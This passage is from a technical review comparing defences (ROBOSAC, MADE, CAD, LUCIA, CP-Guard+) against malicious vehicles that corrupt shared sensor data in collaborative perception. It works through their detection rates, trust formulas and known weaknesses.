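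Under the box version of CCLoss, missing detections alone wouldn't cause this rejection, because the score counts only the ego vehicle's boxes, but false detections could. If the dirty sensor also produces four false boxes and the honest group corrects them, only eight of the 12 ego boxes have a match, and each correction counts against the teammates that made it.

Hu and colleagues propose that the vehicle monitor the health of its sensors and compare its LiDAR with its camera before it penalises another agent. This could reveal dirt on one sensor, but fog may affect both. A lorry can block the view even when both sensors work perfectly. Hu and colleagues leave their proposals for all three limits to future work and report no tests of them.

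*All Vehicles Can Lie* takes its reference from an earlier frame, which could help if a sensor fails suddenly. But if dirt builds up slowly on the sensor, the earlier frame may be affected too, and after a long failure the last good frame will no longer match the traffic.

Honest teammates can also disagree with a healthy ego vehicle because of errors in position or timing:

- **Pose error.** If a teammate's estimate of its heading is wrong by one degree, an object 60 metres away from it shifts by about a metre. For a car 2 metres wide, a sideways shift of that size reduces the IoU to about 0.3.
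- **Delay.** A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. If the car is 4 metres long, its old and new boxes have an IoU of 0.48, just too low to match at a threshold of 0.5. Parked cars still match, so the same delay does more harm to the score in moving traffic.

These figures assume that the fused box follows the teammate's data. The ego vehicle's own features may instead pull the box back towards the right place, or the detector may report two boxes. *GCP* cites existing methods that correct position and timing errors, including CoAlign for position and CoBEVFlow for timing, but gives no false-alarm rates for its own defence when these errors occur. Hu and colleagues also warn in *CP-Guard+* that complex, fast-changing scenes may cause false positives.

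False alarms can be common even before an attack begins. In simulated scenes, Liu and colleagues found that LUCIA flagged 25% to 27% of honest agents at the threshold they used, while ROBOSAC rejected at most 3%.

Wrongly excluding a teammate matters most when that teammate sees something the others cannot. In their study of deceptive physical objects, Liu and colleagues found that average precision (AP) fell by at most 6 points across all scenarios, but by as much as 13 when the attacker could choose the scenario.

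## Do other ways of checking teammates do better?

ROBOSAC's random draws take time, leave out honest teammates, and give an attacker several chances to pass the check. Some other defences avoid random draws and instead test each teammate alone, compare several vehicles' reports on the same patch of road, or inspect the feature maps before fusion.

### Testing each teammate alone

Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *MADE*, test every teammate separately. The ego vehicle fuses its own map with one teammate's map and then does the following:

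1. **Compare the boxes.** It scores the fused boxes against the ego-only output with the average cost that CCLoss later adopted, but without the final division.
2. **Compare the maps.** It subtracts its own map from the fused one and passes the difference through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Zhao and colleagues trained this network only on differences between honest vehicles, so it rebuilds unfamiliar patterns badly. A large error is therefore suspicious.
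3. **Turn both scores into p-values.** As in GCP, it compares them with honest scores collected in advance.
4. **Decide.** It excludes the teammate if either p-value is at most 0.025, or if both are at most 0.05.

The last step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for two tests. It limits false alarms for one teammate, whereas GCP applies the procedure to the whole team. With five honest teammates and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the vehicle would wrongly exclude at least one teammate in about 23% of frames.

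The table shows AP at an IoU of 0.5 under a PGD attack of medium strength. The attacker was one of three teammates on V2X-Sim and the only teammate on DAIR-V2X, which uses real recordings. The last row is for a vehicle that knows who the attackers are.

| Defence | V2X-Sim, no attack | V2X-Sim, attack | DAIR-V2X, no attack | DAIR-V2X, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 36.4 | 65.0 | 36.6 |
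| ROBOSAC | 59.5 | 52.4 | 65.0 | 42.2 |
| Box comparison only | 61.9 | 57.7 | 64.9 | 58.5 |
| MADE (both tests) | 61.1 | 58.5 | 60.6 | 59.2 |
| Attackers known | 61.8 | 59.8 | 65.0 | 59.4 |

MADE scores within about a point of perfect knowledge under both attacks, and it needs no attacker ratio. But on the real recordings it lowers AP by 4.4 points when nobody attacks, which is about four-fifths of the gain from the roadside unit. The map comparison causes nearly all of that loss. It adds less than a point under attack, so a vehicle that is rarely attacked would do better with the box comparison alone.

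The false alarm rate also exceeded its target on V2X-Sim, where Zhao and colleagues aimed for 5% and measured 5.5% to 7.6%. They had collected the honest scores in scenes with two or three vehicles and tested in scenes with four. The p-values are reliable only if the honest scores come from traffic similar to what the vehicle encounters in use.

These results also help explain the puzzling DAIR-V2X test in CP-uniGuard. Hu and colleagues reported 36.6 without a defence, 42.2 for ROBOSAC and 59.4 without an attack. The same three figures appear in the attack column above, where 59.4 is the score of a vehicle that rejects its malicious teammate and uses only its own sensors. Hu and colleagues apparently copied the figures and mislabelled the last one. If so, CP-uniGuard's 58.3 is just below the ego vehicle's own score, as expected when the only teammate is an attacker. ROBOSAC's 42.2 means it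 accepted many attacked messages.

Weak attacks are harder for MADE to detect. When Zhao and colleagues halved the attack limit, MADE caught 59% of attackers instead of 96%. Attackers who cooperate are also a problem, because each can keep its damage small enough to pass its own test. When all three teammates were malicious and cooperated, MADE's AP was 44.0, below the 49.6 the ego vehicle would have had alone.

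Zhao and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. If an attack removes one of 20 cars and changes nothing else, the average cost with φ = 1 is (0.9 + 1) / 20, or 0.095, for a car detected with a confidence of 0.9. Fusion with honest teammates would produce about the same average cost if it shifted the boxes slightly, lowering their average IoU with the originals to about 0.9. The box comparison will miss the removal unless honest teammates almost never cause shifts of that size.

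### Comparing maps of free and occupied space

A false car covers about 10 square metres of a perception range of more than 4,000, so averaging over the whole scene hides it. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues proposed collaborative anomaly detection (CAD), which looks for contradictions at particular places and lets honest teammates act as witnesses:

1. **Draw a map.** Each vehicle removes the ground from its point cloud, using RANSAC to find the road surface, and groups the remaining points into objects. It marks the road as occupied, free or unknown. Places hidden from its sensor are unknown, and so are distant ones.
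2. **Share it.** The vehicle sends the map with its feature map and adds the speed of each object, so that receivers can correct for small differences in timing.
3. **Compare the maps.** If one vehicle marks a place as occupied and another marks it as free, the ego vehicle raises an alert. It then merges the maps, trusting its own where it has a clear view and treating other disputed places as unknown.
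4. **Check the boxes.** The ego vehicle raises an alert if a box in the fused output stands on free road, or if an occupied place has no box.

This can protect the pedestrian behind the delivery van. If an attacker deletes her from the fused output but an honest car across the junction marks her position as occupied, the fourth step finds an occupied position without a box.

Wang and colleagues object that the attacker can send a false map too. If that map marks the pedestrian's position as free, the two maps conflict, and the ego vehicle leaves that position out of the final check. The conflict still raises an alert about the area behind the van, but the alert doesn't identify which map is false. Zhang and colleagues suggest identifying the attacker by majority vote, which works only if honest vehicles outnumber attackers. CAD also doesn't produce a corrected set of boxes, and it detects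 nothing in areas that no honest vehicle can see.

### How well does CAD detect removals?

Published results for CAD seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that it detects 91.5% of attacks with a 3% false-positive rate. Wang and colleagues write that it detects only about 40% of removals and does about as well as random guessing. In the 2026 benchmark tests, Tao and colleagues found that it did far better than Wang and colleagues describe. The table compares results for targeted removal with intermediate fusion, which both papers give for the Adv-OPV2V scenarios.

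| | Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Tao and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds without a defence | 99.3% | 98.0% |
| Defence success | 83.6% | 90.1% |
| True positives | 42.5% | 72.0% |
| False positives | 2.2% | 1.0% |

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different measures. The figure of about 40% is the true-positive rate, which seems to count individual errors rather than whole attacks. Against untargeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues report 100% defence success with a true-positive rate of only 34% to 40%, perhaps because detecting one error is enough to expose an attack that causes many. The two papers differ by only 6.5 percentage points on defence success.

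The comparison with random guessing uses the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives at every threshold. Wang and colleagues report an area of about 0.5, the same as random guessing. But random guessing with a 2.2% false alarm rate would catch only 2.2% of attacks, not 42.5%. The area and the 42.5% detection rate can both be right if the curve rises steeply and then flattens because the remaining removals leave no contradictions to detect, even with a looser threshold. Wang and colleagues also mention false alarm rates of up to 60%, which presumably come from the flat part of the curve. The highest rate in Zhang and colleagues' main results is 10.3%.

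That leaves a gap of 30 points in true positives, which may come from different thresholds for the size of a contradiction or different ways of counting. A difference in attack strength is unlikely to explain it, since the removals worked almost equally well in both papers and CAD checks only the boxes and the occupancy maps.

Sharing occupancy maps also helps the attacker. Tao and colleagues designed an attack that uses the maps to find where the whole team is uncertain and puts false objects there. CAD's success fell from 83.5% to 32.0% against insertions and from 90.1% to 78.2% against removals. Removals may have been less affected because the attacker can't choose where a real car is. In 2026 tests with slightly moved cars, Zhang and colleagues found that noise in real recordings weakens CAD further.

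### Giving suspicious maps less weight

Many learned fusion methods use attention, which compares the maps at each location and gives more weight to those with higher similarity scores. Wang and colleagues found that an attacker can raise its own score. In a simulated traffic jam with 50 vehicles, the attacker's message received more than 90% of the weight even though the attacker had changed it only slightly.

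Their defence, LUCIA, reduces this influence with a trust score for each vehicle. It first shrinks the maps by averaging blocks of neighbouring cells, which makes small position errors matter less. For each vehicle i, it then adds up the distances to all the other vehicles' maps:

dᵢ = Σⱼ ‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖₁

Here Xᵢ is the shrunken map of vehicle i, and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between two maps. The trust score is

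Tᵢ = 1 − exp(dᵢ) / Σₖ exp(dₖ).

Suppose the ego vehicle has one honest teammate and one attacker. The ego vehicle's map and the honest teammate's map are 1 unit apart, and the attacker's map is 5 units from each of them. The distances total 6 for each honest vehicle and 10 for the attacker, which gives trust scores of 0.98 for each honest vehicle and 0.04 for the attacker.

If the attacker has raised its similarity score to 8 while the others have 1, ordinary attention gives it 99.8% of the weight. LUCIA changes this in three steps:

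1. It multiplies each similarity score by the vehicle's trust score, which cuts the attacker's from 8 to about 0.28.
2. It converts the new scores to weights in the usual way. The attacker now gets 20%.
3. It multiplies the weights by the trust scores and rescales them to add up to 1, which leaves the attacker with 0.9%.

The first step is essential. If LUCIA multiplied only the final weights, the attacker would still have 95%.

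The next table shows how often the target of a removal attack stayed in the fused output. In the last column, the attacker knew about LUCIA and made small changes to an exact copy of the ego vehicle's map.

| Fusion method | Target in sight | Target out of sight | Attacker copies the ego map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 93.95% | 52.75% | 86.74% |
| CoAlign | 94.93% | 59.97% | 87.47% |
| Where2comm | 94.69% | 71.92% | 90.35% |
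| V2VAM | 85.86% | 37.68% | 55.73% |

Wang and colleagues give the CoAlign figure of 94.93% in their abstract and the Where2comm figure of 94.69% in their introduction. Both are for objects that the ego vehicle can detect itself. They say that against the ordinary attack, LUCIA always gave the attacker a trust score of 0 and every other vehicle a score of 1. If so, the remaining honest vehicles also could not detect most of the lost objects that were out of the ego vehicle's sight.

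LUCIA adds about a millisecond per frame, compared with 0.3 to 1 second for ROBOSAC on the same computer. The claim that LUCIA has 300 times less overhead is based on these times, which exclude the fused pass that any vehicle needs. If that pass takes 27 milliseconds, as Li and colleagues measured, a whole frame takes about 28 milliseconds with LUCIA and at least 327 with ROBOSAC, or roughly 12 times as long. ROBOSAC also had a budget of ten draws in this test, and it would take less time if it found a clean group early.

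### When the trust scores fail

LUCIA's trust scores add up to one less than the number of vehicles, regardless of what the maps contain, so the total distrust is always exactly one unit. This suits a team with exactly one attacker, as in all of Wang and colleagues' tests, but causes problems when a team has no attacker or more than one. The table uses the same distances as before, 1 between similar maps and 5 between different ones.

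| Team | Trust in ego vehicle | Trust in each honest teammate | Trust in each attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego, 1 honest, 1 attacker | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Ego, 1 attacker | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| Ego, 2 attackers with similar maps | 0.04 | – | 0.98 |
| Ego, 2 honest, 2 attackers with similar maps | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

With two vehicles, the distance is the same in both directions, so both vehicles always score 0.50. An attacker with a similarity score of 8 would keep 97% of the weight. The dataset includes scenes with only two vehicles, so this also conflicts with the reported attacker trust of 0 in every test. Either Wang and colleagues left those scenes out or their program differs from the printed formula.

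If two attackers send similar maps, the ego vehicle becomes the outlier and ignores its own sensors. ROBOSAC can't fail this way because it always compares teammates with the ego-only output. Attackers can succeed even when they are a minority. In the last row, two attackers that both raise their similarity scores to 8 would together get 89% of the weight. Wang and colleagues leave colluding attackers to future work.

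A team without attackers has the opposite problem, because the formula still assigns its full unit of distrust. If one honest vehicle's map differs clearly from the rest, that vehicle loses most of its influence, even though its map may well differ because it can see around a corner. This may be why LUCIA flagged about a quarter of honest agents in Liu and colleagues' tests.

The result of the test in which the attacker copies the ego vehicle's map is also surprising. Under the formula, the attacker and the ego vehicle should look alike, and an honest third vehicle should look suspicious. Wang and colleagues report that the attacker's trust stayed near zero because even small changes made its map inconsistent. That would require the changes to outweigh the normal differences between two honest viewpoints.

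### Training a network to recognise attacks

LUCIA judges feature maps with a fixed formula. In CP-Guard+, Hu and colleagues instead trained a classifier to judge them. The ego vehicle subtracts each teammate's map from its own and passes the difference to the classifier, which labels the teammate honest or malicious. The vehicle then fuses the maps from teammates labeled honest, so it never has to compute trial sets of boxes.

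To train the classifier, Hu and colleagues generated 42,200 labelled examples from 9,000 V2X-Sim frames, using PGD, BIM, C&W, single-step FGSM and random noise as the attacks. Part of the training objective pulls the honest examples into a tight cluster and pushes the malicious ones away from it. This is meant to make even attacks unlike any in the training data fall outside the honest cluster.

On test examples with an attack limit of 0.1, the classifier caught about 99% of PGD and C&W attacks and all BIM attacks, but only about 56% of FGSM attacks and random noise. With a limit of 0.25, it caught at least 92% of every type. It flagged fewer than 0.2% of maps from honest teammates throughout.

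These detection rates don't fit well with the AP results. At a limit of 0.5, the classifier caught every C&W attack in the test set, but the vehicle's AP in the driving scenes was 60.6 under C&W and 69.5 under PGD. If the vehicle had excluded every attacker in both cases, it would have lost only the attacker's contribution, and the two scores would have been almost the same. MADE did better under this C&W attack, with an AP of 64.7.

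At the weaker limit of 0.25, CP-Guard+ averaged 71.9 across the attacks, compared with 65.3 for MADE and 62.2 for ROBOSAC. Its lead grows to more than 24 points at the stricter IoU of 0.7, but this larger lead is suspect. MADE and ROBOSAC each lost about 20 points between the looser and stricter IoU, while CP-Guard+ lost two. In Li and colleagues' own tests, ROBOSAC lost only 2.3 points under PGD. Recognising attackers better wouldn't make the bounding boxes so much more precise, so the two older defences may have run with a different detector.

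Attacks outside the training data are a greater concern. In CP-uniGuard, Hu and colleagues themselves criticise CP-Guard+ for generalising poorly to unseen attacks and for needing examples of malicious maps, which are hard to collect on real roads. In their tests, performance did not drop much when they withheld the attack from training, but the training data still included similar attacks.

A targeted removal is a harder test of generalisation. Zhang and colleagues' 2023 attack changes only a square 5 metres wide, about 0.6% of the area a V2X-Sim map covers. A classifier that has learned to recognise changes across the whole map might overlook such a small change.

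*The Latent Guardian*, presented at ICML 2026, proposes another feature-level defence, Cerberus, which looks for conflicts in the structure of the feature maps, the direction of their feature vectors and the distribution of signal strength. According to the abstract, Cerberus cut the success rate of attacks to as low as 0.05% and restored AP to 0.88. The 0.05% is a best case, and the abstract omits the type of attack and the number of attackers, so these results can't be ranked against LUCIA's.

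### The designs side by side

The number of network passes below is for a team of five teammates, and ROBOSAC has a budget of seven draws.

| Defence | What it trusts | What it needs beforehand | Passes per frame | Does it catch targeted removal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | Ego-only output | Attacker ratio, threshold | 2 to 8 | Rarely: 14% in Tao and colleagues' tests |
| MADE | Ego-only output and honest examples | Honest scores from similar traffic | 7, partly in parallel | Untested by Zhao and colleagues; probably often missed |
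| CAD | Ego vehicle's map, then honest witnesses | Road map, size thresholds | 1, plus drawing and comparing maps | 84% to 90%, if an honest vehicle sees the place |
| LUCIA | Agreement among all vehicles | Attention-based fusion | 1 | 86% to 95% in sight and 38% to 72% out of sight, with one attacker |
| CP-Guard+ | Its training data | Examples of honest and attacked maps | 1, plus a classifier for each teammate | Unknown: its training attacks were untargeted |
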